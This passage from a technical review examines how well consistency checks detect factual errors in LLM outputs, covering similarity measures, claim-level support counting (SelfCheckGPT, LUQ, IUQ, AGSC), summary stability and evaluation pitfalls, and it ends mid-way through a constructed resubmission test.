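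The same researchers used GPT-4o to alter summaries in seven ways that should not introduce errors, such as paraphrasing, shortening and replacing a statement with a logically equivalent negation. Nobody checked the changes by hand, so a few may have introduced real errors. None of the six measures they tested was fully stable. AlignScore fell sharply when the legal summaries were paraphrased, shortened or reworded with negations. MiniCheck's scores changed very little overall, but it had trouble with the negations. A tester who paraphrases a summary and sees its score fall therefore can't assume that the facts have changed.

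### Which measures agree with people

In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 3,000 people rated how similar pairs of model responses were in meaning. Across all pairs, the rank correlation with these ratings (1 would mean the same ordering) was 0.71 for BERTScore, 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.75 for sentence embeddings. BLEU, a word-overlap measure from translation research, reached 0.74, so the more sophisticated measures had almost no advantage over it.

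However, the responses averaged only 53 tokens, and the results varied widely. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.91 for one model's answers to reading questions, which averaged 19 tokens, but between 0.51 and 0.57 for another model's replies to everyday prompts, which averaged 134 tokens. The models and prompts also differed, so length may not be the cause, but there is little reason here to expect good results on a full page.

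*LIDS* (Park, Fan and Lv, 2026) tested similarity measures on summaries. The paper's own measure, also called LIDS, compares the main themes of a summary with those of its source.

1. BERT produces an embedding of 768 numbers for each token, and these form the rows of a table.
2. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into layers. Layer l has a direction v_l and a strength λ_l, and the strongest layer comes first. Park and colleagues treat the layers as themes.
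3. The program combines the strongest k layers into one overall direction. With an ordinary decomposition, the published formula simplifies to d(k) = Σ s_l λ_l² v_l, where s_l is 1 or −1 and fixes the sign of each layer.
4. The score is the largest absolute cosine between the summary's d(k) and the source's d(k) over all values of k.

Squaring the strengths gives the first layer much more weight than the others. If the first three strengths were 10, 3 and 2, their weights would be 100, 9 and 4, and the combined direction would have a cosine of 0.995 with the first layer's direction. Changing "two" to "three" mainly affects one row among the hundred or more in a typical summary, so it should barely change the score.

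To check LIDS against human judgement, 48 people graded 30 summaries of one news article. The summaries ranged from excellent to very poor.

| Measure | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.98 |
| LIDS | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.69 |
| BLEU | 0.23 |

BERTScore did best, though LIDS was about six times faster. Both clearly did better than word overlap, but telling an excellent summary from a very poor one is much easier than finding one wrong number in a good one. Half of each grade was for clear writing and brevity, and every score compared a summary with its source rather than with another summary. Neither study had people compare two long summaries with each other, which resubmission requires.

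A similarity measure can also agree with human ratings without detecting individual errors. On the biographies used by Bouchard and colleagues, BERTScore applied to whole texts correlated with accuracy at 0.54 to 0.67, which for some models was nearly as good as checking each claim, but it did not show which claim was wrong.

### Choosing a threshold and a judge

A tester has to choose a threshold to turn a similarity score into a decision. *Toward Epistemic Stability* used 0.85, but that threshold would have very different effects with other measures. If the score were the average agreement over 20 claims, a summary could contradict three of them and still pass. ROUGE-1 would reject paraphrase C, which is accurate but scores only 0.55. With LIDS, a summary on an unrelated topic could pass, since the highest-scoring one in Park and colleagues' experiment reached about 0.87. A more reliable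 way to set a threshold is to collect pairs of texts whose factual differences people have marked and find the cut-off that separates them best. The tester would need to repeat this for a different measure or a very different length of text.

*Toward Epistemic Stability*, a paper by researchers at the air-conditioning company Trane Technologies, had GPT-5 write two project plans for a system that collects sensor data. Both came from the same prompt, and GPT-5 wrote the second without seeing the first. It then rated how closely the two plans matched in the requirements they covered and the depth of coverage. If the rating was below 0.85, GPT-5 wrote another plan and compared it with the previous one, up to five plans in total. The method returned the last plan.

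The researchers warn that letting the model under test decide whether its own outputs agree risks "circular approval". Suppose GPT-5 tends to omit security testing. Both plans may leave it out, and GPT-5 may not detect the omission when it compares them. The high rating then reflects the same blind spot in both plans and in the comparison. Even when the plans differ, a model that treats a task as unimportant may ignore its absence from one of them. In some runs, the plans passed the threshold although their task lists differed materially. For example, one plan could include the set-up of automated software testing and release while the other did not.

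The evaluation had the same weakness, because GPT-5 judged its own work. It rated the final plan better than the first in 75 of 100 runs, the same in 18 and worse in 7. All 100 runs used one prompt, so they show how much the results varied on a single task. In a later test, GPT-5 named three flaws in its first draft and revised it. It preferred the revision in all ten runs, but it was again judging its own work.

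The researchers suggest replacing GPT-5's similarity rating with the cosine similarity of the two plans' embeddings, but had not checked whether the two kinds of score agree. GPT-5 would no longer judge the similarity, but the dilution problem would return, since one missing task hardly changes the embedding of a long plan. A model from another developer could instead compare the plans claim by claim and list the differences. It would be less likely to miss the same things as GPT-5, but it couldn't find an omission common to both plans without the original requirements.

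## Checking biographies and other factual passages claim by claim

Researchers have tested consistency checks on factual passages more than on any other long texts. They usually choose biographies, because a program can look up each claim in the person's Wikipedia article. Most of these checks leave the output unaltered. The tester asks for the same biography several times and counts how many of the other versions support each claim. Other checks turn the claims into questions for the model, so parts of its output become new input.

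### Counting support in other versions

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, which MetaQA outscored on short answers, as a test for passages (*SelfCheckGPT*, 2023). The tester samples several more passages from the same prompt and scores each sentence of the first passage by how well the others support it. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the five ways they measured support: BERTScore, entailment, shared word sequences, questions about the passage, and a direct request to a model.

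Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Clara Marsh was a bridge engineer. She was born in Leeds. She won a design medal in 1968." The tester asks the model for four more biographies of Marsh and checks each claim against them.

| Claim | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, ship designer | 0.75 |
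| Born in Leeds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Won a design medal in 1968 | Yes | No, in 1971 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 0.25 |

The passage score is the average, 0.67. Suppose Marsh actually designed ships, came from Leeds and never won a medal. A tester who looks up every claim with support below 0.5 will catch the medal error but miss the wrong profession, because three of the four other versions repeat it.

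The original test set for SelfCheckGPT contains 238 passages written by GPT-3, with a human label for each sentence. In *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024) count only 12 of the passages as factual, so flagging every passage would be right 95% of the time. Their own method was right 83% of the time, and the two versions of SelfCheckGPT they tested were right 43% and 57% of the time. So the set is a poor test of whether a method can pick out bad passages, though its sentence labels are more useful.

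Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, turned the same idea into an uncertainty score for a whole set of passages:

S(r, r′) = average of p_e / (p_e + p_c) over the sentences of r

C(r) = average of S(r, r′) over the other versions r′

U = average of 1 − C(r) over all the versions

The ratio is the contrasted entailment score from the bridge example, so a version that doesn't mention the medal might get about 0.4, as the missing repair cost did. The medal's support would then be (1 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.45, and the passage would score 0.73. LUQ repeats this for each of the other versions, so U measures how much the model's output about Marsh varies in general and is not a score for any one biography.

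To test LUQ, Zhang and colleagues used FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a biography into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Across six models, the correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where −1 would be ideal. LUQ beat the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT on every model, but by only 0.01 to 0.07. Checking claims instead of sentences strengthened the correlations by another 0.02 to 0.06. When GPT-3.5 declined to answer the 15% of questions with the highest uncertainty, the average accuracy of its remaining biographies rose from 68% to 75%.

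Part of this correlation probably reflects fame. Zhang and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate and more consistent about people who appear often in Wikipedia. A score that measured only fame would also correlate with accuracy, but a reader couldn't use it to decide which sentence to check.

### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to paragraphs by questioning the model about each claim. They had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then drew three new answers to each question. They computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. They chose this over regenerating each sentence from the text before it because a new sentence might describe someone's family where the original gave a profession. That would look like uncertainty about the facts when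 only their order had changed.

The researchers tested this method on 150 hand-labelled claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little online coverage. The score had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. Like the short-answer version, this method misses errors that the model repeats.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give another reason to take claims out of their passage before checking them. A model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so a passage rarely contradicts itself even when it starts from a mistake. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B for five biographies of Rory Byrne, a car designer, three described an architect. One of these credited Byrne with a firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false but consistent with one another.

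Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, works as follows.

1. Sample five passages and have the model split each into claims.
2. Have the model write up to three questions for each claim. "Rory Byrne is an Irish architect" becomes "What is Rory Byrne's profession?"
3. Ask each question three times in a separate session, without showing the passage.
4. Have the model estimate how far the answers contradict the claim and all the claims before it, from 0 to 1. Subtracting the average from 1 gives the claim's answer agreement, F.
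5. Calculate the claim's support, S, which is the share of the five passages that entail it, including its own.
6. Carry doubt about each claim forward to later ones.

Fan and colleagues call F "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the model's own answers and involves no source document. The same model writes the passage, generates the questions, answers them and grades the answers.

Steps 2 and 3 are a limited form of resubmission, because the tester doesn't alter the passage and the model doesn't write a new one. Each claim goes back to the model as a question with the answer removed, which makes the answer harder for the model to copy.

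For Byrne's profession, one answer was "architect" and two were "civil engineer". The model gave them contradiction scores of 0.5, 1 and 1, so F was 0.17. The 0.5 is odd, because "architect" is incomplete but agrees with the claim. None of the three answers gave the right profession, so the questions revealed doubt but didn't provide a correction.

The questions were less useful for one of the invented awards. The model answered with other awards, which did not clearly contradict the invented one, and F was 0.72. But no other passage mentioned the invented award, so its support was only 0.20. Questions and repeated passages can therefore catch different errors.

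### How a bad claim affects later ones

The sixth step of IUQ gives claim i a penalty:

Wᵢ = Σ (1 − Fⱼ) e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims j = 1 to i

The exponential makes a claim's influence fade with distance, at a rate set by λ. In the Marsh example, suppose one answer about her profession agrees with the passage and two contradict it, so F is 0.33. The answers about Leeds and the medal contradict nothing, so F is 1 for both. If influence halves with each claim, the penalties are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.17.

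The paper then defines uncertainty as S × W. Fan and colleagues can't have intended this, since it makes uncertainty rise with support. Using the support scores from the table, the uncertainties for profession, birthplace and medal would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.04. The medal claim, which is false and has the least support, would get the lowest uncertainty. The paper's explanation and results imply a score that falls as support rises.

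One simple alternative, not from the paper, is to use S × (1 − W) as a confidence score while W stays below 1. That gives 0.25 for the profession, 0.67 for Leeds and 0.21 for the medal. Both false claims now rank below the true one, although Leeds loses a third of its score only because it follows a false claim.

### What the questions added

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people from the FActScore set and 50 subjects from LongFact, a set of prompts on topics such as the Watts riots and the Kepler space telescope. GPT-4o labelled the claims using Wikipedia. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models.

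| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Support from the five passages alone | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality, based on a graph of claims and passages | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Entropy of the answers to the questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |

Simple support accounts for most of IUQ's performance. In Fan and colleagues' component tests on four models, adding the questions raised the average AUROC on biographies from 0.825 to 0.849, and carrying doubt forward raised it further to 0.856. This last, small gain depends on the formula, since two alternatives, one linear and one cumulative, did worse than not carrying doubt forward at all.

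They also tested their explanation for why the questions help. If a model invents details to fit what it has already written, the answers should be compared with earlier claims. A version that used later claims instead averaged 0.846 on biographies, against 0.864 for the original. Fan and colleagues take the gap as support for their explanation, but the later-claims version also stopped comparing the answers with the claim that prompted the question, which could account for some of the loss.

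The reported confidence intervals for the correlation between score and correctness are probably too narrow. They seem to be calculated as if thousands of claims were independent, but claims from one passage can be right or wrong together, as Byrne's were. The AUROCs may also be too high if they pool claims from all 50 people, because a score can then do well just by separating inaccurate biographies from accurate ones.

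### The 2026 comparison of methods

In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues compared the main choices in a single experiment. They varied the size of the pieces they scored (sentences or claims), the evidence used to score them, the measure of agreement, and how they combined the scores. The five models wrote biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

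The first two columns below give the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best measure of agreement for each method. The last two estimate the computation needed to check one passage with 25 claims in five sentences, using ten further passages or, for the question method, one question per claim, answered six times.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model outputs | Classifier comparisons |
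|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for each claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
| Graph of claims and passages | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | 750 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |
| Support for each sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 | 50 |

The graph method links every claim to the passages that entail it and scores claims by how central they are in the resulting network. It was never much better than counting support, and it needed about three times as many model outputs. Asking models to state their confidence in each claim reached 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies, usually better than the question method.

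Splitting sentences into claims had a clear benefit. Between 65% and 79% of the claims in the biographies were correct, but only 35% to 53% of the sentences were. These figures are not quite comparable, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence wrong. Splitting was also reliable. In a manual check of 410 claims, only one misstated the original passage, though 13 could not be understood on their own.

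Plain entailment scored claims better than the ratio used in LUQ, which generally did better than non-contradiction. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, their AUROCs were 0.79, 0.77 and 0.72, respectively. Using three extra passages instead of one raised the AUROC by roughly 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five added less than 0.01. A tester could therefore halve the number of passages in the table with little loss of accuracy.

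### Why questions helped in one study and failed in another

Bouchard and colleagues found that asking questions was the weakest way to check claims, while IUQ improved when it added questions. The two studies used the answers differently. Bouchard and colleagues measured only whether the new answers agreed with each other, so the claim that Marsh was a bridge engineer would get a perfect score if every answer called her a ship designer. IUQ compares the answers with the claim and combines the result with support from other passages.

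IUQ's results on answer entropy fit this explanation. That score also doesn't measure whether the answers match the claim, and it did much worse than support. The evidence favours supplementing repeated passages with questions, provided that the tester compares the answers with the original claim.

Some claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but it gives the answer away.

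Fang and colleagues break each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, and check each part separately. For the subject, they ask the model a question narrowed by other well-supported facts. For the relation, the model fills in a blank, and for the object, it chooses from a list. Removing the subject question lowered the method's F1 on 300 articles written by ChatGPT from 0.55 to 0.36, so this form of question seems to help.

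Fang and colleagues also show that splitting a passage into claims can hide errors in how the claims are connected. The word "for" makes "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity" false, but the sentence splits into two true claims, that Einstein proposed the theory and that he won the prize. They estimate that about 10.5% of the samples in their two main datasets contain errors of this kind. Their method scored an F1 of 0.93 on a collection of such cases, but the published scores are consistent with every passage in that collection containing an error. If so, flagging every passage would have scored 1, and the test doesn't measure false alarms.

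### AGSC: a cheaper variant

In April 2026, Luo, Qiu and colleagues proposed in *AGSC* to split only some sentences into claims. When the classifier finds mostly neither entailment nor contradiction for a sentence, a model splits it into claims only if the probabilities of entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1. Otherwise the method skips the sentence as irrelevant. It also groups sentences by theme before averaging their scores. The whole process took about 60% less time than the claim-level version of LUQ.

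| Correlation with factual accuracy | LUQ | LUQ with claims | AGSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.55 | −0.57 | −0.71 |
| Biographies, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.33 | −0.52 | −0.65 |
| Biographies, Llama3-70B | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| LongFact, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| LongFact, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| LongFact, Llama3-70B | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

AGSC looks clearly better on two of the three models' biographies, but there is reason to doubt the explanation, because its theme weights cancel out in the published formulas. Suppose one theme has six sentences with an average uncertainty of 0.2 and another has two with an average of 0.6. Weighting each theme by its size gives (6 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6) / 8, or 0.3, which is just the average over all eight sentences. The same happens when sentences belong partly to several themes. Yet Luo and colleagues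 report that switching to a different grouping method weakened the correlation for GPT-4.1-mini's biographies from −0.71 to −0.53, so the experiment must have used some calculation that the formulas leave out.

Skipping sentences is also risky, because AGSC could ignore an isolated invention that counting support would catch. If only one version mentions an invented award, the others neither support nor contradict it. When the classifier gives "neither" a probability above 0.95, the probabilities of support and contradiction must differ by less than 0.05, so AGSC skips the sentence.

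The LUQ columns here show weaker correlations on biographies (−0.32 to −0.55) than the 2024 experiments did (−0.60 to −0.85). The correlations on LongFact are weaker still. The models and prompts differ, so the cause is unclear, but a strong result on one set of biographies doesn't guarantee a similar one elsewhere.

### What checking costs

Counting support takes fairly little compute because a small entailment classifier can do most of the comparisons. Asking questions takes a lot because the number of model calls grows with the number of claims. In the IUQ experiment, a typical GPT-4o biography had 20 claims, which led to 44 questions and 133 answers. If every step is a separate call, checking one biography takes about 300 calls: 1 to extract the claims, 20 to write questions, 133 to answer them, 44 to judge the answers and 100 to check the claims against the five passages.

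Checking also used far more tokens than writing. Five passages took about 1,300 tokens to write and about 252,000 to check. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than the graph method, but their baseline includes nearly 100,000 tokens spent grading claims against Wikipedia. A user without an answer key would skip that stage, and IUQ would then use about 81% more tokens than the graph method.

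Doubling the length of a text increases the tokens needed to count support about fourfold, because the text contains roughly twice as many claims and the checker must compare each one with passages that are also twice as long. A 2,500-word text would therefore need around 100 times as many tokens as a 250-word biography.

### What the scores are good for

Claim scores help decide what to look up first. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, the discarded half therefore contained about 23 of the 28 errors, along with 27 correct claims. A person who checked only that half against Wikipedia would find roughly four fifths of the errors. Deleting it unchecked would also remove more than a third of the correct claims.

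The remaining errors are well supported, and they may matter more as models improve. In the LUQ study, the IUQ study and the 2026 comparison, scores on biographies were weakest for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which in each case was the model that made the fewest errors or contradicted itself least. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025.

Accurate models also make the tests harder to run, because a few wrong labels distort the results much more when real errors are rare. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and a second model compare them with Wikipedia. The second model marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers inspected these and changed 15 of the labels, which left five contradictions among the 88 claims that Wikipedia could settle. If all 15 had been true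 claims and nobody had checked the labels, even a perfect uncertainty score would have had an AUROC of only about 0.63. Earlier studies found better labels. Two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims in Bouchard and colleagues' check, and FActScore had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings in Zhang and colleagues' check of 50 biographies.

### Why biographies are an easy case

Biographies of one person tend to include the same facts. The LUQ prompt specified birth, education, career and awards, which makes this overlap more likely. Luo and colleagues found that detailed prompts like this generally gave stronger correlations than simply requesting a short biography. Most methods did worse on LongFact and on the science and geography questions, where the subjects varied more. In a summary, low support for a claim may only mean that other summaries left it out.

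The question methods also assume that a claim makes sense, and has an answer, outside its passage. "Where was Clara Marsh born?" meets both conditions. Questions about the bridge summary must be asked with the report supplied, so the answers show what the model reads in the report rather than what it learned in training. If the tester asks which sister owns the house in a story without supplying the earlier chapters, the model can only guess. If the tester supplies them, the model may repeat whatever they contain, including the mistake.

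## Checking summaries against each other and against the source

A summary is easier to check than a biography in one respect, because the tester has the source text it should agree with. Many studies still compare summaries of the same document with each other, as they do with biographies. This comparison exposes errors only if faithful summaries resemble each other more than unfaithful ones do.

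### Three versions of the consistency hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues, whose eight datasets included two sets of news articles with summaries, stated this idea in three ways:

- **Sim-Correct:** correct outputs resemble other correct outputs more than incorrect outputs do.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct outputs resemble each other more than incorrect outputs resemble each other.
- **Sim-Any:** correct outputs resemble all the other outputs more than incorrect outputs do.

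Suppose a model writes two correct summaries and two incorrect ones. The correct pair has a similarity of 0.6, the incorrect pair 0.2, and the mixed pairs 0.35. Sim-Correct holds because 0.6 is greater than 0.35, and Sim-Separate holds because 0.6 is greater than 0.2. Sim-Any also holds, because a correct summary has an average similarity of (0.6 + 0.35 + 0.35) / 3, or 0.43, to the other three, while an incorrect one has 0.30. But if the incorrect summaries share a mistake and have a similarity of 0.9, their average rises to 0.53. Sim-Any and Sim-Separate then fail, while Sim-Correct still holds. Sim-Any is the only version a tester can use without knowing which summaries are correct.

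Xiao and colleagues had two open models summarise 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a set of BBC articles. They generated 30 summaries per article, five at each of six temperatures. All three versions held on average, but less strongly than for questions or database queries. For questions, the similarities of correct answers clustered near 1 and those of incorrect answers near 0. Even correct summaries varied widely, which the researchers explain by saying that a correct summary can be written in more ways.

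For short answers, scores based on Sim-Any had an AUROC of 0.85 on questions about a passage and 0.80 on trivia. The researchers give no AUROC for summaries, so the study doesn't show how well agreement identifies bad summaries.

There are also two reasons to discount the average result. First, the main test pools all the articles, so it could succeed because some articles are easy and produce summaries that are both similar and correct. Agreement might then be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same article. Second, the researchers used shared words to measure both the similarity between summaries and their correctness, which they judged against a reference. Two summaries that each have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 to a reference must have at least 0.6 to each other, even if their facts are wrong. The threshold for correctness was much looser than that, so the overlap between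 the measures didn't guarantee that similar summaries would count as correct, but it would make that more likely.

### A hundred summaries of one article

Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, measured how much summaries vary when the prompt stays the same. Three small open models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, each summarized 96 documents 100 times, for a total of 28,800 summaries. The documents were 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court judgments.

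The researchers scored every summary with BERTScore, which compares it with a human-written reference, and AlignScore, which compares it with the source. AlignScore uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and averages the scores of the summary's sentences.

They then defined a stability coefficient for each document:

stability = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

For one news article, the BERTScores of 100 summaries by Llama 3.2 ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, which gives a stability coefficient of 0.70. The coefficient depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it can fall but never rise as the tester generates more summaries. It also measures the stability of the scores, not the content, so two summaries with no facts in common would count as perfectly stable if they scored the same.

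Results for another news article show why stability is a poor stand-in for quality:

| Model | Average similarity between summaries | BERTScore stability | AlignScore stability | Average AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Llama had the most stable AlignScores because most of its summaries scored close to zero. Gemma's scores covered almost the whole scale, but their average was four times as high as Llama's.

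Bhatnagar and colleagues treat stability as a proxy for trustworthiness but don't test whether it predicts errors. Gemma's summaries resembled each other most on 93 of the 96 documents, and Gemma had the highest average AlignScore on 75, which is encouraging but may only mean that Gemma is the best of the three models. A user needs to know which of one model's summaries to doubt, and the paper doesn't report whether the summaries least like the others had the lowest AlignScores.

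The researchers also conclude that BERTScore is the more trustworthy measure because it varies less. But a measure can also vary little because it is insensitive, and BERTScore barely changes when one number in a summary is wrong. The researchers describe summaries of news articles as the least factually reliable, partly because AlignScore varied most on them, but length may explain some of that variation. The reference summaries averaged 58 words for news, 204 for medical papers and 880 for judgments. If the generated summaries were about as long, one unsupported sentence would change the average far more in a news summary than in a summary of a judgment.

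### How the quality measure changes the ranking

Because a summary's quality is usually a matter of degree, researchers often use the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) instead of the AUROC. The PRR is 1 if an uncertainty score ranks the outputs perfectly by quality, 0 if it does no better than a random order, and negative if it does worse.

Suppose three summaries have quality losses of 0, 0.5 and 1. In the ideal order, the running totals are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, with an average of 0.67. For a random order, the expected average is 1. If ranking by an uncertainty score swaps the first two summaries, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with an average of 0.83. The PRR is then (1 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.5.

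The quality losses depend on how summary quality is measured, and *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this choice matters by grading 14 uncertainty methods with 31 quality measures. The table shows the PRRs of the four black-box methods on GPT-3.5's summaries of XSum articles. The first method counts the distinct meanings among repeated summaries, and the second is a continuous version of that count. Eccentricity measures how far the summaries spread out in a graph of their similarities, and the last method uses the average word overlap between them.

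| Quality measure | Number of meanings | Continuous count | Eccentricity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.021 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| Overall rating by GPT-3.5 | −0.014 | −0.098 | −0.104 | −0.102 |
| UniEval, factual consistency | −0.033 | 0.316 | 0.375 | 0.483 |
| SummaC, factual consistency | 0.045 | −0.030 | −0.049 | −0.120 |

The first two rows rank the methods in opposite orders, although some of the gaps are tiny. The last two rows also reverse each other, which is more troubling because both measures are supposed to detect unfaithful summaries. Word overlap is by far the best method under UniEval but the worst under SummaC, where it does worse than a random order. Averaged over all the quality measures, each of the four methods had a PRR slightly below zero on these summaries.

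He and colleagues ran each experiment once and say they set the temperature to 0 to limit variety. If they also used that setting for the repeated summaries, these methods had little disagreement between summaries to measure.

They also used 100 dialogue summaries in which people had marked seven types of error. Every uncertainty method they tested beat a random order at finding information absent from the source, but none beat it for all seven types. The other types included contradictions, opinions presented as facts, and changes of certainty, such as "may close" becoming "will close". The difference may arise because invented details vary from one summary to the next, while a model may misread the same sentence the same way each time.

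Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found a similar problem with short answers. Perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under the model that generated it, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases. That rose to 44% when they chose the most favourable measure of correctness for each method. Answer length alone rose from 31% to 56%. A researcher could therefore make a weak method look strong by choosing the measure of correctness that favours it.

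Random mistakes in the labels do less damage to a ranking than systematic ones. If a judge mislabels a share p of the outputs at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues give the measured value as

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the labels are incorrect, a true AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and the AUROCs of other methods shrink towards 0.5 in the same proportion. These figures assume that right and wrong outputs are equally common. If only 10 of 100 summaries were wrong, the AUROC would drop to about 0.70, because incorrect labels lower it more when wrong summaries are rare.

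Their remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts, then average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the estimate. They tested this on questions, not summaries. Only one of the 14 earlier studies they list evaluated uncertainty scores on summaries.

### Disagreement about wording and disagreement about facts

Better quality measures don't necessarily make agreement between summaries more useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) used AlignScore for summaries and tested a common score that estimates, from a model's probabilities, how widely its possible outputs are spread. The PRRs were much lower for summaries than for questions or translations:

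| Model | Questions | Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.033 |
| Mistral | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.007 |
| Falcon | 0.414 | 0.317 | 0.159 |

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found the same split with a different method. When a model's own outputs disagreed more, its translations tended to be worse, as expected, but its XSum summaries tended to score slightly higher on ROUGE. Disagreement between different models was correlated with lower ROUGE scores, but only weakly (−0.213).

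Translations can also be worded in many ways, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A translator has to convey everything in the source, whereas a summariser chooses what to include.

Internal scores can also miss a single difficult detail. In *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026), a model had to copy strings of zeros, some of which contained a single 1. As the strings grew longer, perplexity became almost the same for strings with and without the 1, as did another probability-based score. Scores based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, still differed between the two kinds of string, but computing them requires access to the model's internals.

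The best evidence that agreement between summaries indicates faithfulness comes from comparing their facts. Tomov and colleagues turned each of 20 sampled summaries into a set of relations, then built a new summary from the relations that appeared in at least half of the samples. They compared its AlignScore with those of an ordinary summary and the sample closest on average to the others.

| Model | Ordinary summary | Most typical sample | Majority relations |
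|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.838 | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.863 |

The improvement is consistent but small. A majority vote could raise AlignScore just by dropping difficult content, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the new summaries also matched the human references slightly better than the ordinary ones did. Rewriting the relations as text may also have helped, since AlignScore is sensitive to wording. The experiment is still evidence for counting how often each fact recurs rather than measuring how similar whole summaries are.

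### Checking claims against the source

If the source is available, the tester can check whether it supports each claim, without using the other summaries. AlignScore and SummaC do this automatically, as does a language model given the source and one claim at a time.

These checkers make mistakes. He et al. compared 15 quality measures with the human error labels on the dialogue summaries, again using PRR. Averaged over the seven error types, every measure did worse than a random order. For contradictions, the PRR was −0.60 for SummaC and −0.08 for both UniEval's consistency score and GPT-3.5's consistency rating. Results this poor may reflect a fault in the calculation, and 100 summaries would contain few errors of some types. Even so, they don't support using these older checkers unsupervised. MetaRAG's results were much more encouraging, though they cover only 67 short responses.

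A source-based checker can also flag something a reader would want, such as the year the bridge opened, if the engineers' report doesn't mention it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) that this penalises human writers, who deliberately add background more often than models do. When they checked lay summaries of scientific papers against the source alone, the human-written references scored below the average of five leading models from early 2026. The references' scores recovered when the researchers also checked claims against outside knowledge.

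The prompt for those summaries invited explanations of technical terms, while the prompts for the study's other four datasets forbade outside information. The tester therefore needs to read the prompt before deciding whether an added fact is an error.

### A resubmission test for the bridge summary

No published study appears to have run the following test, so its design and figures are constructed. It uses the original one-sentence bridge summary.

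1. Split the summary into claims: the bridge has six piers, two have cracks, and the council may close it in spring.
2. Prepare an unchanged copy and a reworded copy, in which "may close" becomes "is considering closing".
3. For each claim, prepare a copy with a plausible false value, such as "four" instead of "two".
4. Put each copy in the user's message with the report, and ask the model to correct anything the report contradicts and return the whole summary. Do this five times in separate conversations.
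5. Repeat step 4 without the report, asking the model to correct anything it believes is wrong.
6. Compare the new summaries with the original claim by claim.

When the tester changes "two" to "four", the model can restore the original number, retain the false one or write a third.

| New summary | With the report | Without the report |
|---|---|---|
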